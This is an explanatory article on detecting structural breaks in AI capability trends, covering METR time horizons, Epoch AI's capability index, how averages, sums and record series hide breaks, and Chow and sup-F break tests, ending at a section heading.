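# Detecting structural breaks in AI progress trends with disaggregated indicators

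## What are the headline trends in AI progress, and what counts as a break in one?

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, as opposed to the scatter of single points around it. The break date is an analyst's estimate of when the trend changed. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers and forecasters often sum up progress in one line on a chart, called a headline trend, and extend it to predict what AI systems will be able to do next. If the pace has changed but the line does not yet show it, the prediction will be wrong by more each month. To try to detect the change sooner, analysts use disaggregated indicators, which are separate series that each track a single skill, domain, laboratory or input within the headline trend.

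Discussion of AI progress focuses mainly on two headline trends. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

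### What a missed break costs

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A forecaster that spring who wanted to project the time horizon of the leading models 346 days after the release would naturally have used the growth rate from METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. A doubling time of 207 days, which rounds to seven months, gives 1.67 doublings in that span and a projection of about 3.2 hours. METR's fit to models released since 2024 has a doubling time of 89 days, which gives a projection of about 15 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on day 346, and METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours.

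The comparison favors the faster rate. METR fitted the 89-day doubling time in January 2026, so no forecaster could have used it a year earlier, though METR did say in its 2025 paper that the trend might have sped up since 2024. The 12-hour value comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Unlike the 60-minute value, it was calculated after METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

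The estimates at both ends of the comparison are also uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's intervals as 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If the slower trend started at 106 minutes, it would reach 5.6 hours, just inside the range for Opus 4.6, so one pair of models cannot establish a break. But in less than a year the two rates lead to forecasts of about 3 and 15 hours, a difference large enough to change plans based on them.

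People who work closely with the data have also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making forecasts for 2026 when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The 2019 to 2025 growth rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the researcher's forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

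### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled human anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. It pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. For 29% of the tasks no usable human time exists, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note in their statistical re-analysis, and there an expert's estimate stands in. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

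p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the model's probability of success. h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the predicted success rate is 80% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks.

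A one-hour horizon means that the model has even odds of replacing an hour of human labour, not that it can work unattended for an hour, as one of the 2025 paper's main authors explains in a clarification from METR (2026). Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

The method requires tasks that the model fails. Without them, little data constrains the upper part of the curve, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. METR's January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and human completion times for five of those. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

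### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI rests on a model by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Single benchmarks are of little use for long trends, because a hard one shows no difference between weak models and an easy one shows none between strong models. Ho and colleagues therefore placed models and benchmarks on one scale, with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

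C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. They fitted all the C, D and α values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since the equation uses only the difference between C and D, they fixed the scale by setting D = 0 and α = 1 for one benchmark, WinoGrande.

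On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65. The equation predicts that GPT-4 scores 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 scores 93%, a gap of ten percentage points. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with D = 2.65 and α = 2, it predicts 11% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-5, a gap of 39 points. The index tracks the difference in capability, which is 1.05 units in both cases. Epoch AI publishes the ECI in rescaled units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

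Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures a model's abilities, but they use one for simplicity. The gaps between a model's actual scores and those the equation predicts can show its particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for instance, score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images.

Epoch AI measures the trend with a frontier series, which includes only models that scored higher than every earlier model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out three weeks later and scored 152.0, so it is not in the series. A frontier series can never fall, and it has few data points. Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models over four years produced a series of only 17 points.

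Neither METR nor Ho and colleagues use release dates in their estimates; they matter only for plotting the results. The steady growth on both charts is therefore a finding rather than something built into the method, and the same would be true of a break.

### Jumps, bends, curves and noise

A trend on a chart may seem to speed up for several reasons, and the right forecast depends on the reason. The invented index below has one value per period.

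| Pattern | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Jump in level | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Change in slope | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 |
| Smooth curvature | 100 | 106 | 114 | 124 | 136 | 150 | 166 |
| Steady trend with noise | 100 | 113 | 118 | 133 | 137 | 154 | 158 |

A jump in level adds ten points once, so a forecaster who misses it stays ten points too low permanently. After a change in slope, the error grows without limit. The speed-up factor, the slope after a break divided by the slope before it, is 2 in the change-in-slope row. Both patterns are breaks if they last. They both have the value 150 in period 4, so forecasters can't distinguish them from the first observation after the change.

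This distinction is central to a current dispute over Anthropic's models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a one-off step at Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that this explanation no longer fits when the company's unreleased models are included, and that the slope itself then looks steeper.

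The smooth curve has no break date, because each gain is two points larger than the one before. Fitting one straight line to periods 0 to 3 and another to periods 3 to 6 still gives slopes of about 8 and 14, which could be reported as a 1.75-fold speed-up at period 3. The acceleration is real, but the date is an artefact of fitting two lines. This matters for published work such as Epoch AI's two-line fit, which puts a near-doubling of the ECI's slope in April 2024. Epoch AI says it did not compare that fit with smooth exponential growth.

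Finally, noise can look like any of the others for a while. The last row gains 17 points between periods 4 and 5 although its underlying trend never changes. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's series shows a trend over several years but not over shorter windows. Its example is slightly overstated, because it describes the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, as overlapping substantially, while in the original METR values that Epoch AI reprints they barely touch, at 9.7 and 9.5 minutes. The general point still holds, and Lee reaches the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact.

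### The same series on two scales

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a raw scale and equal multiples on a logarithmic scale, so a quantity with a constant doubling time forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. For example, a horizon of 60, 120, 240, 480 and 960 minutes in successive periods doubles every period, so a logarithmic chart shows no break. In raw minutes, the average gain rises from 90 per period over the first two steps to 360 over the last two, and a two-line fit would suggest a large break. Conversely, a horizon that gains 60 minutes every period is straight in raw minutes but flattens steadily on a logarithmic chart.

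A sharp corner in a continuous curve would survive the change of scale, but one new point every few months is too few to show how sharp a corner is. Whether a bend counts as a break therefore depends on which scale the analyst expects to produce a straight line. METR expects one for the logarithm of the time horizon, and Epoch AI expects one for the untransformed ECI. These choices are more compatible than they seem, because Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with their capability score (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Steady growth in the ECI thus corresponds to a constant doubling time in the horizon.

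Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each METR task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As models pass through the easier range, their progress will seem to speed up and then slow down, even if they improve at a constant rate.

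### Where the headline trends stand

METR's public time-horizon series has reached the limit of what its task suite can reliably measure. The last addition to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian also describe the plot as ending there. The January table remains the reference for growth rates, and gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The shorter doubling times in later windows suggest acceleration, but either a break or a smooth curve would produce them. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

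In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, the ECI frontier rose from 125.8 points with GPT-4 to 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro. The later segment rises about 15 points a year.

The newest estimate covers only Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, that can include unreleased models. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and published its results on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on the AECI since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range for the speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

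Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to a series that doesn't fit this picture well. It tracks the length of tasks from OpenAI's own research work that the company's systems complete with 80% success. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The AECI and OpenAI's series cover different companies and kinds of work, so both can be right, but together they give reason to doubt that a single trend line can represent all of AI.

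### What extrapolation assumes

Extending a trend line relies on the continuity assumption, which is that whatever produced the past slope will go on producing it at the same rate. METR has a good empirical reason for using an exponential, which fitted the time horizons of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but that fit is evidence about the past. Ho and colleagues extended their own trend of 0.55 capability units a year to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warned that such a forecast leaves out the drivers of the trend. The interval assumes a constant slope, so it does not account for the chance of a break.

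The drivers are mostly things that developers put into a model. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely in this way, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, in late 2024. A new training method or a shortage of chips can change one driver well before the effect appears in an index of finished models.

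This explains the interest in disaggregated indicators. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for monitoring that follows several indicators at once and can detect discontinuities, whereas current practice mostly extrapolates trends. Several kinds of disaggregated series already exist. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd splits the revenue of frontier AI companies by firm. Total revenue looks nearly straight on a logarithmic chart, but OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

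METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon measure of AI capabilities from software to other tasks, including self-driving and computer use. METR cautions that the data for many of these benchmarks are less robust than in its original study.

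## How can a total stay smooth while one of its parts changes course?

A lasting change in one skill, or at one laboratory, affects a headline trend only through the calculation that produces it. Some headline series are averages, some are sums, some keep only record scores, and some reduce many scores to one number per model. Each of these calculations can hide a real break for months or years, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long.

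### Averages

Take an invented index that averages five domains: coding, mathematics, vision, science and writing. Each domain gains 15 points a year, and so does the index. If coding doubles its pace to 30 points a year, the index speeds up only to 18, because (4 × 15 + 30) / 5 = 18. A speed-up factor of 2 in coding has become a factor of 1.2 in the average. When all parts start at the same pace and one part with weight w speeds up by a factor s, the average speeds up by a factor of

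1 + w(s − 1)

With 20 equally weighted domains, a doubling in one of them gives 1.05, or 15.75 points a year instead of 15.

Six months after the break, coding is 7.5 points above its old trend, but the five-domain index is only 1.5 points above its own. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 differ by 2 points on the ECI, which rises at about the same pace as this index. Someone watching only the index could mistake the 1.5-point gap for ordinary scatter.

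Sometimes breaks in two parts cancel out in the average. If coding goes from gaining 15 points a year to 25 while mathematics drops from 15 to 5, the index still gains 15, although the trend has broken in two of its five parts. This is plausible, since a developer that moves researchers and computing power from mathematics to coding would slow progress in mathematics and speed it up in coding. Benchmarks near their maximum score can have a similar effect in a plain average of scores, because progress in their domain appears to slow even if the models keep improving.

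An offset can also lead analysts to the wrong cause when it ends. If mathematics returns after twelve months to 15 points a year, the index speeds up from 15 to 17 points a year. An analyst would date the break to that month, a year after coding changed, and mathematics would look like the source of the new pace.

### Sums

Revenue, computing power and the amount of work AI systems do are sums, so large parts affect the total more than small ones. Suppose 99 units of some quantity double every year and one more unit starts to grow tenfold every year.

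| Year | Slow part | Fast part | Total | Growth of total | Fast part's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 198 | 10 | 208 | 2.08× | 5% |
| 2 | 396 | 100 | 496 | 2.38× | 20% |
| 3 | 792 | 1,000 | 1,792 | 3.61× | 56% |
| 4 | 1,584 | 10,000 | 11,584 | 6.46× | 86% |

Each year's growth factor for the total is 2 + 8 × the fast part's share at the start of that year. That share starts at 1%, so the fast part is hard to see in the total for the first two years. By the end of year 2 the total is 496, compared with 400 if everything had doubled each year. This puts the total less than four months ahead of the old trend, a gap that is easy to overlook on a logarithmic chart. A forecaster who extended year 2's growth factor of 2.38 would expect a total of about 2,800 in year 4, about a quarter of the true figure.

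The total bends most in years 3 and 4, even though both parts have grown at constant rates since year 0 and only their shares of the total have changed. A two-line fit to the total would therefore find a break well after the fast growth began. In Todd's split of AI revenue by firm, Anthropic likewise grows much faster than OpenAI, yet the total looks nearly straight.

### Records

A frontier series includes only record scores, so it contains no information about a laboratory that is behind. Suppose the leading laboratory gains 15 points a year and a rival, 10 points behind, doubles its pace from 15 to 30. The gap closes at 15 points a year, so the rival catches up in eight months. Until then, the frontier series is the same as it would have been without the break. Afterwards it rises at 30 points a year, and an analyst would date the change eight months too late. The delay is longer if the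 rival has no model ready to release in month eight. Models that a company keeps for internal use never appear in public data.

The delay is the gap divided by the difference between the rival's new pace and the leader's. If the rival speeds up only to 20 points a year, it needs two years to catch up. If it triples its pace from 5 to 15, it never catches up, and the record never shows this large break. The record can also hide a slowdown. If the leader stalls and a close rival passes it at the leader's old pace, the record keeps rising as before.

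Real gaps between the top laboratories are smaller than 10 points. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in their data, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among others, were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or roughly 5 points on the published ECI scale. A laboratory that doubled its pace would close a gap of that size in about four months.

They also simulated a sudden acceleration and tried to detect it from the frontier models. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. This result probably understates the delay in detection when a trailing laboratory speeds up, because the accelerating quarter in the simulation started on the same trend line as the other models and had no gap to close.

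### One number per model

According to Epoch AI, the ECI now combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one capability number per model. If a model improves in only one domain, no single number can match all its scores.

In a simplified example, a model scores 50% on each of ten benchmarks, two of which test coding. All ten have the same difficulty and a slope of 1. Its successor gains one full capability unit in coding and nothing elsewhere, so it scores 73% on the two coding benchmarks and still 50% on the other eight. The single capability estimate that best fits these scores by least squares predicts their mean, 54.6%, on every benchmark. That corresponds to a capability gain of 0.19 units instead of 1. The rest of the change appears in the residuals (actual minus predicted scores), which are +18.5 percentage points on the coding benchmarks and -4.6 on the others.

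The choice of benchmarks also affects the total. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight. If someone split both coding benchmarks in the example, the successor's gain would be 0.31 units instead of 0.19, even though its abilities would be the same.

The difficulty estimates can also absorb part of a break, because the fit adjusts them together with the capabilities. Suppose that all new models have a general capability of 2 but a coding ability of 3, and that only these models take a newly published coding benchmark. They score 50%, so its difficulty relative to coding ability is 3. But the fit gives each model a capability of about 2, so it sets the difficulty near 2. The predicted score is then correct, so there is no residual, and the index doesn't rise. Scores from older models would reveal the mistake, because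 with a coding ability of 2 they would get 27%, not the predicted 50%. But developers and evaluators often don't run old models on new tests, and Ho and colleagues warn that the difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain.

The single number predicts benchmark scores quite well. The average R² between predicted and actual scores is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The prediction errors follow a pattern by laboratory. Anthropic's Claude does better than predicted on code and worse on images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini models score higher than predicted on the image-based GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks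 that combine text and images.

These residuals can shift without a visible change in the headline number. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude score above their general ECI in software engineering, and earlier ones scored clearly below it in mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics gap is less than one point. If the narrowing is real, Claude's mathematics has recently improved faster than its general ECI.

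### How many dimensions benchmark scores have

Principal component analysis is a more systematic way to look for what a single index leaves out. It replaces a table of scores with a few weighted sums of the columns, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

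The first component captures about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly even, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is in effect a general capability score much like the ECI. The second captures far less, and is only borderline significant when compared with components from random data of the same shape. It has positive weights on The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment, which all test multi-step work or computer use. It has negative weights on two vision benchmarks and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

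The five models that score highest on this second component are all Claude models, hence "Claudiness" in the title. Ho and colleagues describe the profile as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. "Agentic tasks" would be a better label than "coding", since none of the largest weights belongs to a pure coding benchmark.

The number of components depends on the tests and models analysed. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found three factors behind language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while the other found a single general factor. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover enough kinds of ability. Epoch AI also filled in missing data in its table using the five most similar models. This probably makes models look more alike than they are, and would make a break in one domain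 harder to find.

A strong general factor also doesn't mean that there is only one ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not simply their number. These correlations are high for AI models. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category.

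However, correlated scores don't imply correlated breaks. Suppose coding scores in five successive years are 0, 10, 30, 40 and 60, and mathematics scores are 0, 20, 30, 50 and 60. Both series rank the years identically, so their rank correlation is 1. But the yearly gains are 10, 20, 10 and 20 in coding and 20, 10, 20 and 10 in mathematics, so whenever one speeds up, the other slows down. As long as newer models are better at nearly everything, scores in different domains will correlate strongly, whether or not a change of pace in one domain spreads to the rest.

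### Common factors and private movements

Economists faced the same problem with national totals built from millions of households and firms. In *Implications of Aggregation with Common Factors*, Granger (1987) showed that a total's behavior depends largely on the influences all its parts share, even if those influences matter very little to any single part.

A simple version of the argument gives each part two components, a common factor f and an idiosyncratic movement e that is independent of all the others:

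part i = f + eᵢ

In an average over N parts, f keeps its full size, because it is the same everywhere. The e terms partly cancel, and their variance falls to 1/N of what it is in one part. If f accounts for a share s of the variance of each part, its share of the variance of the average is

Ns / (Ns + 1 − s)

A common factor that explains only 1% of the variance of each part explains 50% of the variance of an average over 100 parts, and 91% over 1,000. AI benchmarks have a much larger common share. If half the variance of each benchmark were common and the rest independent, the common factor would explain 98% of the variance of an average over 40 benchmarks. The rest isn't fully independent, as the Claude pattern shows, but the calculation helps explain why a capability index can look smooth even when its component benchmarks don't.

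Averaging smooths away a break in one part's own movement, along with the other idiosyncratic movements, but it keeps a break in the common factor at full size and removes most of the noise around it. If each of the five domains has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 5 / √5, or about 2.2 points. The table gives the distance from the old trend one year after the rate of progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, as a multiple of the noise.

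| Which domains speed up | Coding series | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| All five | 3.0 | 6.7 |

If only coding has changed, the coding series is the better place to look. If every domain has changed, the average shows the change more than twice as clearly as any single domain. In an extreme case, a common break might raise each of 100 series by only 0.3 standard deviations, too little to notice in any one of them, and still raise their average by 3 of its own standard deviations. Granger similarly warned that research on individual units may miss the components that determine the total.

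His result needs many parts of comparable size. It fails for the sum in which one part grows tenfold a year, because by year 4 that part makes up 86% of the total and movements specific to it no longer average out. It also fails for totals with only a few large contributors, such as the revenue of frontier AI companies.

Whether breaks in AI progress are mostly common or mostly private depends on why one factor explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise everything together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

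The article leans slightly towards the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also mentions the heavy spending on specialised training data, though that would fit the deep world too if training on one task helped with others. In a deep world almost every break would be common, so a headline index would be the right place to look for breaks. In a contingent world private breaks are possible, but common ones can still occur, because a surge or collapse in investment would affect work on every skill at once.

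### Smooth training, sudden skills

A similar puzzle arises in language model training, on a much shorter timescale. Training loss, the prediction error that training reduces, usually falls smoothly, yet some abilities appear abruptly. Abrupt gains can add up to a smooth total when they happen at different times. If ten skills each add 10 points in a single step, one skill per period, the total rises in a straight line by 10 points per period. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a theory of this kind, in which a model learns discrete units of capability at different times because some are common in the training data and others rare.

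In-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict what comes next, is a well-documented example. Researchers can isolate it by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th (a token is a word or part of one). This measure changes abruptly in a short stretch of training, but the overall loss curve has only a small bump at the same point.

A total can stay smooth when its parts change course at different times. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares two training runs of the language model BERT. In the standard run, the model's predictions from short, medium and long contexts all improved suddenly at about the same time, and the loss dropped visibly. In the other run, where the researchers suppressed one internal structure, the improvements came one after another, starting with the longest contexts, and the loss declined gradually. The comparison isn't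 conclusive because the standard run had fewer saved checkpoints at that stage, which may have made its improvements seem more simultaneous than they were. Still, it matches the arithmetic of common and private breaks.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) ran the most direct test in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and split the total loss into a separate curve for each output token. Grouping similar curves separated the tokens by digit position (units, tens and so on) but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. They then split each token's loss again, by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, and found a group in which 97% of the tokens involved a carry.

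With this second split, 35.5% of the groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened out, compared with none in the first split. The 35.5% may include gentle bends, because Kangaslahti and colleagues took the point of greatest acceleration in each curve as its breakthrough and set no minimum size. The experiments also cover only small models, with 9 million parameters for addition and 40 million for English text. Even so, the gap between the two splits shows that a finer breakdown may reveal nothing if a disaggregated indicator divides the data along the wrong lines.

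Not every apparent jump is real, though. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examines tasks on which larger models seem to succeed suddenly when researchers compare only fully trained models, and finds that performance on those tasks grows smoothly during training. Headline AI trends also include only finished models, released months apart, so part of the abruptness in a single skill may come from the gaps between releases. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities but not all, because sharp changes also occur in continuous measures within single training runs. They also cite an opposite case, in which many components of a model change gradually but their combined effect is abrupt.

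### Steam engines and factories

Even a very detailed breakdown can miss a change, as an example from economic history illustrates. Input-output tables record how much of each industry's output other industries use, and economists rely on them to study shifts such as the move from manufacturing to services. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, ask what such tables would have shown during the Industrial Revolution, had they existed. They would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not that production was moving from homes and workshops into factories. Detecting that move would have required counting new factories and urban textile workers.

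Coyle and Poquiz expect the same problem with AI. A drug company might keep buying accounting and legal services, now produced with AI, while using AI to develop its own products. The table would have the same rows and columns, and the transformation would appear in it only later, through its consequences. Business surveys have a related weakness, because they typically ask whether a firm uses AI, not how much or for what. The share of firms that say yes could stay at a fifth for years while each of those firms multiplied its use many times.

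## How is a trend tested for a break?

A test for a break fits two models to the same data, one with a single trend throughout and one that lets the trend change. The second model has more parameters, so it always fits at least as well, even when there is no break. The test therefore checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than scatter alone would produce.

The classic method comes from econometrics. *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) describes how to test whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. A regression here is the straight line that minimizes the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the data points and the line.

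### The Chow test on eight scores

Suppose a laboratory releases a flagship model every six months, and the first eight score 100, 105, 108, 113, 117, 126, 133 and 142 on some index. An analyst has reason to believe the pace changed after the fourth. The analyst can check this with the Chow test, which takes four steps.

1. Fit one line to all eight scores. It rises by 5.9 points per half-year and leaves an RSS of 43.1.
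2. Fit one line to the first four scores and another to the last four. Their slopes are 4.2 and 8.2 points per half-year. Each leaves an RSS of 0.8, for a total of 1.6.
3. Divide the improvement per extra coefficient by the remaining noise. Two lines have two more coefficients than one (a second intercept and a second slope), and eight scores minus four coefficients leave four degrees of freedom. This gives F = ((43.1 − 1.6) / 2) / (1.6 / 4) = 51.9.
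4. Compare F with its critical value, the level that it would exceed only 5% of the time without a break. With two extra coefficients and four degrees of freedom, the critical value is 6.94.

The analyst can therefore reject the single line. Scatter around an unbroken trend would produce an F as large as 51.9 only about once in 700 series.

If every residual is five times larger but both fitted lines stay the same, the scores become 99.2, 107.4, 105.6, 113.8, 116.2, 128.4, 130.6 and 142.8. The RSS is now 40 for the two lines and 81.5 for the single line, so F falls to 2.1. An unbroken trend would give a value at least that high in 24% of cases. The slope still nearly doubles, from 4.2 to 8.2, but the test no longer detects the change. Failure to reject the single trend is therefore weak evidence that the trend is unbroken, especially in a short and noisy series.

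The critical value of 6.94 also assumes that the noise is independent from one score to the next, normally distributed and equally large throughout. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends the related Wald test when the size of the noise may differ. Unequal noise is a concern for AI indices because, in Epoch AI's data to December 2025, the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's ECI score is 18 points wide, while GPT-5.1's is about 3.

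### Searching for the break date

The analyst in the example chose the date before running the test. In practice, people usually look at the chart first and test the date where the trend seems to bend. A valid way to do this is to calculate F at every possible date and compare the largest value, called sup-F, with a critical value that accounts for the search across dates.

If each side of the break must have at least three scores, the first series has three possible break dates. F is 9.0 for a split after the third score, 51.9 after the fourth and 56.8 after the fifth. The highest F therefore gives a later date than the analyst chose, but the margin is small because the fifth score lies almost exactly on both lines and could belong to either segment.

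The largest of several F values is more likely to pass a given threshold than a single one, so the threshold must be higher. Andrews (1993) worked out how much higher in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The usual theory fails because, without a break, there is no true break date for the estimate to approach, and the search picks the date where the noise looks most like a break.

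In a corrigendum with the same title, Andrews (2003) gives the corrected thresholds for large samples. For two coefficients, such as an intercept and a slope, the 5% critical value of the Wald statistic is 5.97 for one fixed date and 11.72 for a search over the middle 70% of the series, so searching roughly doubles the threshold. Halving these values gives the equivalent F thresholds of 3.0 and 5.9.

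Because eight scores are a small sample, the threshold for F at a single date is already high, at 6.94. A crude but safe correction for testing three candidate dates divides the 5% among them, which raises the threshold to 13.5. The first series still passes easily, but the largest F in the noisy series is 2.4.

Searches for a break normally leave out the first and last 15% of the observations, because a line can closely fit almost any set of very few points. They therefore cannot detect the most recent changes. Hansen points out that such tests have little power near the end of a sample, although that is the critical period for forecasting. Widening the search to the middle 90% raises the large-sample threshold from 11.72 to 12.80 and still leaves out the newest 5%.

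Finding a break is also easier than dating it. In Hansen's example with quarterly US output from 1960 to 2011, the best-fitting break in the forecasting equation is at the end of 1980. One method gives a 90% interval for the date from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for small and moderate breaks, gives 1981 to 2011, which excludes the estimate.

### A null distribution for a short series

Andrews's thresholds also assume that the explanatory variable is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Trend lines violate this assumption because their explanatory variable is time, which only increases. A bootstrap avoids the problem by simulating the null distribution, which is the distribution of sup-F values expected when there is no break.

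To test a series of AI scores for a break, the analyst fits a single line and keeps its residuals, then builds an artificial series by adding a randomly drawn residual to the line at each date. Because the line has no break, any break in the artificial series arises by chance. The analyst runs the whole search on this series, records the largest F, and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as high as the real series's. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used 3,000 artificial series to test their trends in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research judgement.

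The choice of method can change whether a test finds a break. For Hansen's output data, the Wald version of the sup-F statistic is 27, just above the 1% critical value, with a p-value of 0.008. A bootstrap of a slightly different design gives a p-value of 0.106. Hansen concludes that the standard test finds breaks far too often in small samples.

Drawing residuals one at a time assumes that they are independent, which they may not be in a frontier series. If each model builds on the one before, a lucky advance raises every later score. A series with permanent shocks like these has a unit root, in econometric terms, and a run of good shocks can look like a steeper trend. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish unit roots from broken trends among the field's three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years, but these tests need long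 series, and there are none for AI.

### More than one break

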